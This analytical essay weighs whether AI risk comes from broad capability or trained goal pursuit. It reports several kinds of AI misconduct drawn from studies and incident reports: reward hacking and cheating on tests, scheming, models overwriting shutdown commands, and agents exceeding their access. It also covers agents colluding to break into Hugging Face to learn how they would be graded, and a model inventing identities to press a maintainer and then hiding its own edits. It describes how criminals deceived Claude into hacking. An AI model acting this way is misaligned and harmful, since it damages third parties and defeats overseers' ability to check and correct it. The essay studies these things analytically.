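| Officials | Administer the state and monitor opponents | Resign or refuse |
| Workers | Keep the economy running | Go on strike |
| Weapons researchers | Design new weapons | Warn the public |
| Political advisers | Plan strategy, write propaganda and find gaps in the law | Withdraw their support |

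The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. If, for example, each conspirator independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it would have a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret with 100 conspirators, 36 per cent with 20, and 90 per cent with two. A system that could replace only the weapons researchers would still leave the leader dependent on soldiers and officials. Each further kind of job that AI can do reduces the number of people needed, so the risk depends on how many kinds of jobs AI can do as well as how well it does them.

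The leader could use a different system for each job, provided they all obeyed him. One broad model would make that easier, since whoever set its instructions would control all the jobs. Forethought has a similar concern about secret loyalties, where someone builds AI that appears to serve the public but serves one person. A few compromised systems could pass this loyalty on to an entire AI workforce. Among other things, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, which would divide control without making any model narrower.

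Some of these dangers involve goal-directedness as well as breadth. A secretly loyal system would advance one person's interests against the wishes of the people who thought they controlled it, and a robot army would have to keep carrying out its orders against resistance. The scenario Forethought calls exclusive access is closest to the example of the owner and his machine. In it, only a few executives or officials can use AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and they direct it themselves.

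Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 it judged that AI would notably increase the risk of coups only once it was far more capable than existing systems. Its argument is therefore about why breadth would matter if such systems existed. Evidence about whether weaker models can already replace accomplices has to come from their use in crime.

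### One extortionist and 17 victims

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude looked for vulnerable organisations, broke into their networks, sorted the stolen data, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note designed to frighten each victim.

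According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operator gave Claude a set of preferred methods and falsely told it that the work was authorised security testing. Claude still made many of the decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

This resembles the kind of plan people worry about when they discuss combined skills. Breaking into a network, analyzing financial accounts and writing messages to frighten executives are different abilities, and the later steps relied on what Claude had found in the earlier ones. The laboratory experiments on skill combination had not put such different skills into one plan. A narrow hacking system could have stolen the data, but the operator would have had to do the financial analysis and writing or find someone else who could.

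It is harder to say how much the breadth added. Anthropic claims that a single operator can now have the impact of an entire criminal team, but elsewhere in the same report it says more cautiously that such attacks would be harder and slower for one person to carry out by hand. It does not report how many victims paid. A threatening letter is fairly easy to write, so most of the benefit may have come from help with the intrusion, and a narrow system could have given that help.

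Another case in the report shows more clearly how one model can fill several gaps at once. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, in a scheme that earned money for their government. Claude helped them invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and do the work. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The regime had previously needed years to train people for such jobs. A coding model or a translation program alone would have met only part of their need, because they had to get through interviews in English and then do the technical work.

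Breadth mattered less to a criminal who charged $400 to $1,200 a package for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. This person seems to have depended on Claude mainly for programming, so a good narrow coding model might have worked just as well.

### A state espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

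Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, got into systems, searched stolen data for valuable material and kept records. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the systems, and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

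The campaign fits the description of a model with no aims of its own, since people chose the aim and made the most important decisions. It is a poorer example of a model without goal-directedness, because Claude spent hours pursuing the goals it was given. The operators also had to deceive Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. A program they had built tracked the attack and moved it from one stage to the next, so some of the linking of tasks happened outside the model.

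The case is also weak evidence about breadth. Nearly all of the work was computer intrusion, and a well-funded state group could presumably have found people to do it. The main benefit was probably speed and cheap labour, rather than skills the group lacked.

There are good reasons to doubt how much difference AI made to the campaign, which Anthropic calls a fundamental shift. Most of the attempts seem to have failed, and the operators relied mainly on publicly available tools. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check them. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the share of the work that AI did, and it doesn't measure how much the group could have achieved without AI. The account comes from Anthropic, which had the records of what Claude did but also sells Claude. Outsiders can't easily check it, because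 Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for.

More recent cases suggest that people with fewer resources can now run similar operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several individual criminals and a state espionage operator each ran sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have required many skilled people even a year earlier. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI took. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't be used to estimate how common such campaigns are.

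The same report covers other kinds of misuse besides hacking, including fraud, surveillance, influence operations and weapons development. So breadth could increase misuse even if no criminal combined two skills, because one product is useful to many kinds of criminal. How much harm this adds depends on whether each criminal could otherwise have found a suitable narrow tool.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for computer misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they organise the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. If that is right, a model can replace much of a criminal's technical knowledge, but the criminal's ability to combine the steps still matters. The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

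### Trials in a laboratory and in conversation

None of these cases can show what the criminals would have managed without AI. That takes an experiment with a control group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet and leading language models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

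That difference is much too small to suggest that the models hindered participants, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. From the pooled results, the researchers estimate that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

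A modest benefit at each step could become a large one over a whole plan. If the models had made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, they would have made the full sequence 2.9 times as likely to succeed. But in the same statistical analysis, the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times, and the upper end of the interval was 2.35. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one procedure, so the trial did not test a whole plan even within biology.

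The results for persuasion are much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around it. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers whose firm had collected for that charity for several years.

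Much of the advantage seems to come from the amount the AI can write. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half. This fading matters more for a political movement than for a fraudster, who may need to convince a victim for only an afternoon. But a fraudster would first have to get the victim's attention, whereas the researchers paid people to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

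Each of these studies tests a single field, and neither compares a broad model with a narrow one, so they don't measure what breadth adds. A trial could measure this by giving people a task that requires, for example, both programming and persuasion. One group would get a broad model, a second would get two narrow systems, each as good as the broad model in its own field, and a third would get only one of the narrow systems. If the second group did as well as the first, the danger would come from how many skills a person has access to, and combining them in one model would add little.

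## The argument that risk comes mainly from trained goal pursuit

The extortionist and the spies decided what they wanted from Claude. People who think the main danger is trained goal pursuit accept that such misuse does harm, but they worry more about harm that nobody directs. They argue that training which rewards outcomes can give a model aims nobody intended, and that a model with a lasting aim has reasons to gather resources and keep people from stopping it. A broadly capable model without such an aim may know how to break into a bank, but it does not use that skill until somebody asks. If so, the risk of loss of control comes mainly from trained goal pursuit.

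### A reward that misstates the intention

Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something close to it. A company that wants good software might reward a model for programs that pass a set of tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behavior that maximises such a stand-in while bypassing the intended objective. Researchers also speak of specification gaming, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes as satisfying the literal objective but not its intent. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a corporation that uses a large team of lawyers to avoid tax legally.

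Training can produce this behavior in a model that almost never cheated before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes an honest attempt 99 times out of 100, and that 60 per cent of those attempts pass. In the remaining attempt, it happens to write a program that quits before the tests run, which the testing software records as a pass. If each pass earns one point, the average score is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.604. Many training methods make an attempt more likely if it scored above the average and less likely if it scored below. Honest attempts score 0.004 below the average, on average, while the trick scores 0.396 above it. So the trick becomes more common, and unless somebody notices, the model may end up doing little else.

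Bengio and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI improves. They appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who trains a model to raise a test score usually gets better software at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the software gets worse. Training can't reward a model for raising the score without improving the software if the model is too weak to find a way to do it. This part of the argument therefore depends on ability as well as training.

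### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing program that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. During training, the coin it was rewarded for reaching always lay at the right end of the level. Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level would have earned identical scores, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. After the coin moved, the program could still play the game, but it ran past the coin.

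More varied training largely fixes this failure. The program ignored the coin less often as the researchers placed it at random in more of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that found the right goal in the new levels without any reward information there. But the researchers knew which two goals their training had failed to distinguish. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every other goal that would also earn high grades, such as convincing the grader rather than answering correctly.

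In a more alarming version, the AI learns to care about the reward itself. Bengio and colleagues compare such an AI to a bear cub that is trained to do tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear may realise that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that understood its own training might take over the computer that records its rewards and try to prevent anyone from undoing this. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, such tampering is the best policy for an agent that maximises long-term reward.

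Even if that is true, a trained system may not be such an agent. The coin program learned to seek a place on the screen rather than points, which fits Drexler's objection that training with rewards does not necessarily produce a system that seeks them. But the wider argument requires only that training sometimes leaves a model with a goal its developers did not choose, which need not be reward.

### Sub-goals that serve many ends

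Instrumental convergence makes odd goals more worrying because they could lead to more than odd behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) explains instrumental convergence as the idea that a model can best satisfy almost any objective by gaining power and resources. Staying in operation is another such sub-goal, since a system that people have switched off can't pursue anything.

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a system earns one point at every step, and a point one step later is worth only a fraction γ as much. Its total is

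1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is 100 if γ is 0.99. If people have a 1 per cent chance of switching it off for good after each step, the total falls to 1/(1 − 0.99γ), or about 50. The system could therefore double its total by making sure that nobody switches it off, whatever the points are for. But if γ is 0.5, so that only the next few steps matter, the total is 2 without the risk and 1.98 with it, and the system would gain only 1 per cent. The incentive depends on how far ahead the system looks, which is another reason to worry about training on long tasks.

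A real system would respond to this incentive only if it understood that people could switch it off and had some way to stop them. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes two experiments in which models behaved somewhat like this. In one, models told to beat a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that normal play could not win. In the other, models asked to shut down partway through a series of maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In both cases, the models were overcoming an obstacle to a goal they had been given, so neither experiment shows that they had goals of their own.

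Some philosophers doubt that goals converge so reliably. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) describes two such arguments. Southan and colleagues argue that these sub-goals may be more limited in timing and dominance than the usual accounts suggest, and Gallow argues that agents with different goals may well choose different intermediate strategies. The formula is similarly limited because it assumes that points keep arriving indefinitely. A system that cares only about a task it will finish in an hour gains nothing from surviving until tomorrow.

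Unwanted aims could also come from sources other than reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues point out that language models learn to imitate human writing, and that humans have goals, deceive each other and try to stay alive. A model might therefore pick up these tendencies from text before anyone rewards it for an outcome.

### The same models with and without a stated goal

If the argument is right, changing a model's aims should change how often it misbehaves, even when its abilities stay the same. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios, each of which gives a model a job, some files and tools, and a harmless task that it can complete honestly. The researchers ran each scenario with and without a long-term goal in the prompt. In one scenario, the model is a security auditor at a bank, and the goal is to gain persistent access to the bank's systems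 and make them depend on the model. The researchers counted how often the model schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued a goal at odds with its task.

Without a stated goal, models schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs. With one, the rate was 81 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 76 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 per cent for o1. Pressure alone, such as a threat to end the model's contract, added only 2 to 8 percentage points.

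Ability was constant here because each model had the same weights, tools and task in both conditions. But the goal came from the prompt, so the experiment can't show that training produces such goals. The auditor's goal also comes close to asking for the misconduct, so a high rate of misconduct partly measures obedience. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given both a goal and a hint, so models would probably scheme less often in ordinary work.

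The scheming rates without a goal are the least certain. Ruan and colleagues used a language model to decide which runs counted as scheming, and checked its decisions against human judgments. The model flagged every run that people had labelled as scheming, and 83 per cent of the runs it flagged were correct. Its overall accuracy was also 83 per cent, which is possible only if it flagged every run in the sample. The check therefore doesn't show how well the model recognises runs without scheming, and false alarms could make up a large part of a rate as low as 22 per cent.

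A short addition to a prompt can change a model's apparent aims. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that encouraged instrumental behavior with prompts that discouraged it. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, the share of answers showing such behavior differed by 79 percentage points between the two kinds of prompt. In the base version, without that training, the difference was 35 points. So training a model to follow instructions can make it much more responsive both to a harmful goal in the prompt and to an instruction not to pursue one.

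### One model at sixteen stages of training

To test the effect of trained aims, researchers have to compare models that were trained differently. Alparslan and colleagues examined 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available reasoning model whose developers published copies from successive stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a test that Yufei He and colleagues built in 2025 to study whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In one task, the model organises a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. Another language model judged whether each answer showed behaviour such as deception or evading shutdown.

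| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behavior |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people or models prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

On a simple version of the argument, this share should rise with reinforcement learning. It did rise at first, although much of the increase came before reinforcement learning began. By the end, it was less than half its level after the first stage. Between those two versions, 13 answers stopped showing instrumental behavior and only 3 started to. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, but Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at the beginning and end of its training.

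The questions stayed the same across versions, but the later versions were probably more capable, because developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and coding. This makes the decline in instrumental answers more interesting. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers gives a model little incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone. Their result may therefore not apply to training on long tasks with tools, where money, access and continued operation could help a model earn its reward.

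The numbers are also less reliable than they look in the table. A second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of answers from the final version but on only 55 per cent at step 200, where the share was highest. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning models write more before they answer, so the judge may have seen fewer finished answers from the later versions. The test also measures only what a model writes about an imagined situation, so a model could learn not to write such things without losing the tendency.

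### Teaching a model to cheat on tests

A cleaner way to study training is to start with one model and change only whether it can earn reward by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) did this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems. They made the tests incorrect, told the model about some ways to cheat, and rewarded it for passing. It could, for example, end the program before any test ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. For comparison, they trained other copies with the loopholes closed.

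They then tested for misconduct unrelated to coding. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. An automated auditor also held simulated conversations with the model to look for other misbehavior.

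Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in 2025. According to Jose and Stastny, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in that study went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their trainers' aims. The new experiment confirms the basic effect with a different model and an environment that anyone can inspect.

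Both groups of models started with the same abilities and practised similar problems, so general skill is unlikely to explain the difference between them, especially as the training lasted only 24 steps. But the groups may not be perfectly matched. If copies that couldn't cheat seldom earned a reward, training would have changed them less in every respect, including their willingness to misbehave.

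In an extra condition, Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. The reward for passing was the same with or without this instruction, so rewarding an outcome did not by itself produce the wider misconduct. The misconduct depended on whether the training presented the cheating as wrong. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

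Changing what the model had read about cheating did not work either. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained some copies on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. These copies then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after they learned to cheat, their misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the instruction. What a model said about cheating was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change its behaviour.

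This is the best evidence here that training can change a model's propensity (how often it does something it is able to do) without changing its skills much. It is weaker evidence about goal pursuit. The models misbehaved more often, but the experiment did not measure whether they also became more persistent or made fuller use of their abilities.

### Willingness and general capability

If breadth itself made models dangerous, one might expect more capable general models to take harmful actions more readily. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) compared 12 models in 5,874 test cases covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation. Each model had a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. The prompt prohibited one tool and described the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the researchers told the model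 that the error was not its fault. The model then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, money or its own replacement.

A model did not need to know how to break into a system, because calling the forbidden tool would do it in the simulation. The results therefore depend mostly on whether a model chose to use the tool, rather than on its skill. The table shows six of the models and the average of all 12.

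| Model | Used the forbidden tool, no pressure | Under full pressure | Under full pressure, tool given a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

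o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the strongest general-purpose models of 2025, yet under pressure Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool more than seven times as often. Something other than breadth must explain most of that difference, and training is the obvious candidate. The models generally knew the rule. When the researchers asked whether they could use the forbidden tool, they said no more than 99 per cent of the time.

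Across all 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety, and concluded that the two are largely separate. Twelve models are too few to establish this, because the 95 per cent interval around the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, which is consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. They also measured capability with a ranking based on people's votes for chatbot replies, which doesn't measure breadth. None of the models is newer than mid-2025.

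The effect of pressure is also hard to separate from the effect of having more turns. A model had at most 12 turns without pressure but up to 156 over the whole test, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted against it. Some of the increase from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent may come from the extra opportunities to use the tool.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model respects rules. Because the permitted tool never worked, a model could score low by giving up, as GPT-4o did at about half of the pressure levels. The test therefore measures goal-directedness, in the sense of pursuing an outcome despite obstacles, together with willingness to break a rule to reach that outcome. People who worry about trained goal pursuit have something close to this combination in mind, although the benchmark doesn't show what kind of training produced it.

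### Propensity without ability

People who worry about breadth can accept all of these results, because a propensity does little harm in a system that cannot act on it. The coin program had learned the wrong goal, and the only consequence was a low score in a video game. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues supplied the dangerous abilities as simulated tools, and they stress that the models could not have carried out such actions unaided.

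Apart from the coin program, every system in these experiments was a general-purpose language model. The experiments compare different degrees of propensity within the bottom row of the earlier table of breadth and goal pursuit, where every system is broad. They can show that propensity matters in broad systems, but not what the same propensity would do in a narrow one, so they are not evidence that breadth is unimportant.

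SchemeArena provides slight evidence that know-how matters even when the goal stays the same. When Ruan and colleagues gave o1 a long-term goal, it schemed in 71 per cent of runs with a brief suggestion about how to pursue the goal and 98 per cent with detailed guidance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose only from 63 to 69 per cent. Detailed guidance also makes it clearer that the prompt is meant to elicit scheming, so know-how may not explain all of o1's increase.

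The more extreme forms of the argument also depend on breadth. To seize and keep control of its own rewards, an AI would have to understand computers and its own training, deceive the people watching it, and secure its supply of electricity. Bengio and colleagues think people could strike a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that wanted to preserve itself but was too weak to overpower them. They expect such a deal to last only until the AI gained the abilities it needed to overpower people, even if its goals never changed.

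If harm requires both an attempt and a success, its probability is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In SchemeArena, a stated goal made scheming roughly three times as common. Tripling the number of attempts would triple the large risk from the broad system but still leave the lone specialist in the invented four-step plan with almost no chance of causing harm.

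But the same multiplication gives zero for a broad system that never makes an attempt, and the claim that dangerous skills would go unused is about such a system. None of the 12 models in PropensityBench fits that description. Even o3, which used the forbidden tool less than any other model, did so in 2.2 per cent of scenarios before it was put under pressure.

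## What the AI break-ins of 2026 show about skills and goals

In 2026, several general-purpose models under test broke into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. PropensityBench gave models dangerous abilities through simulated tools, but these models used their own abilities. The cases may therefore show what breadth adds to risk. Whether they do depends on what task the testers set, which kinds of skill the model used, whether anyone asked for the harmful step, and whether a specialist hacking system could have done the same.

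### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies as agents and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A technical report by OpenAI confirms that the agents obtained passwords and other internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

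METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be checked. Early accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for the test's answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using it. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

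METR's evidence about motive comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. These counts are uncertain because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of the transcripts, and did not have time to check its labels carefully.

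No person asked for the attack, and the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A few considered telling a human, but none did. The agents did ask each other for help, and 25 of the 100 joined at least partly because another agent gave them a job.

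A specialist hacking system could probably have done most of the technical work, but organising it took other skills. Agents divided up the work, settled conflicts and recruited others, sometimes under considerable pressure, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. A system that could only hack would have struggled to recruit and negotiate, although specialists built to work together might have managed with much simpler messages.

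The agents also decided against using one of their skills. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something. The agents turned this plan down while taking part in a much larger crime. Their breadth of skills let them attempt a plan that combined intrusion with persuasion, but it did not determine whether they would.

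### A spreadsheet with missing documents

The behaviour had started two months earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get online by attacking an internal server that supplied agents with software, but the attack failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a file of protein data left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload the file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

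The spreadsheet case is better evidence about breadth than the much larger attack in July. A system that could only fill in spreadsheets would have stopped when it couldn't open the documents. This model could also attack a server, and it did so when the ordinary method failed. Discussions of skill combination usually concern plans that need several skills from the start, but this task needed only one, and the danger came from a skill it didn't require.

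The case is equally good evidence that goal pursuit matters. An equally skilled but less persistent model would have reported that the documents were missing. Removing either the skills or the persistence would probably have prevented the attack, so it is better explained by the two acting together than by either acting separately.

### Three organisations attacked during a simulation

The break-ins by Anthropic's models were more excusable. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed its incident. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Claude's task in each run was to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude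 could look. In fact, Claude did have internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed.

Anthropic had therefore asked for a break-in, but not at these organisations. In one case, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. In another, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, then scanned about 9,000 others and got into one company's application. Both attacks used basic hacking techniques, and a specialist system could have carried them out.

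The third case required skills besides hacking. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious program in a public software library. To do so it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways to get money to pay for one without success, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used passwords from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

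Registering for services and looking for money are ordinary online skills, and a specialist that could only attack software might have failed to register. The episode is also a small example of the kind of sub-goal that makes people worry about goal pursuit. As far as anyone can tell, money was not a general goal of Mythos 5, but it would have helped with the task.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the false prompt supports it. How far Mythos 5 went is harder to excuse, and Anthropic accepts that the model's behaviour fell short of ideal. That behaviour is evidence that the model pushed past many obstacles to pursue a goal it had been given.

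### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the case most like the plans in the skill-combination argument. AISI ran seven models 122 times on hacking challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data, in two simulated computer networks. It left internet access open so that the models could download tools. In ten runs, models went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

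In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

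AISI had neither requested nor prohibited deception. A specialist hacking system could have written the harmful code, but it could not have researched the maintainers or argued with them under false names. This case therefore gives the strongest support of any of the cases to the premise that a narrow system could not carry out the same plan, although a human accomplice could have supplied the missing skill.

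The case is much weaker evidence that the combination works. The plan failed at the step that depended on persuasion, even though Hackenburg and colleagues had found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. Their participants were paid to talk about politics or charity, whereas a maintainer's job includes distrusting strangers' code. AISI also cannot say how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. If it took them for characters in the exercise, the case still shows that it could plan such a deception, but is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive anyone.

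The successful attacks in the 2026 cases relied mostly on computer skills. Intrusion did most of the damage, and none of the attempts at deception that AISI found achieved its aim. But the models used other skills too. Mythos 5 put pressure on the maintainer and searched for a phone number and money. OpenAI's agents organised one another, and some gave harmful changes to Hugging Face's code innocent-looking descriptions. Only two of Anthropic's three cases involved computer skills alone. Almost every test set a hacking task, so hacking was bound to predominate. We can't tell from these cases which skills a model would turn to if it got stuck on a different kind of task, such as selling insurance.

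### Models of similar breadth that behaved differently

All the models in these cases were broad, so comparing them can show only whether models with similar ranges of skill behave alike. They often did not. AISI's results are the easiest to compare because the models attempted the same kind of challenge:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
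| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can both write software, converse and do research, yet the share of runs with unsanctioned action was about seven times as high for Mythos 5. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about 2 per cent of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent publicly posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so much of the difference could come from a single run.

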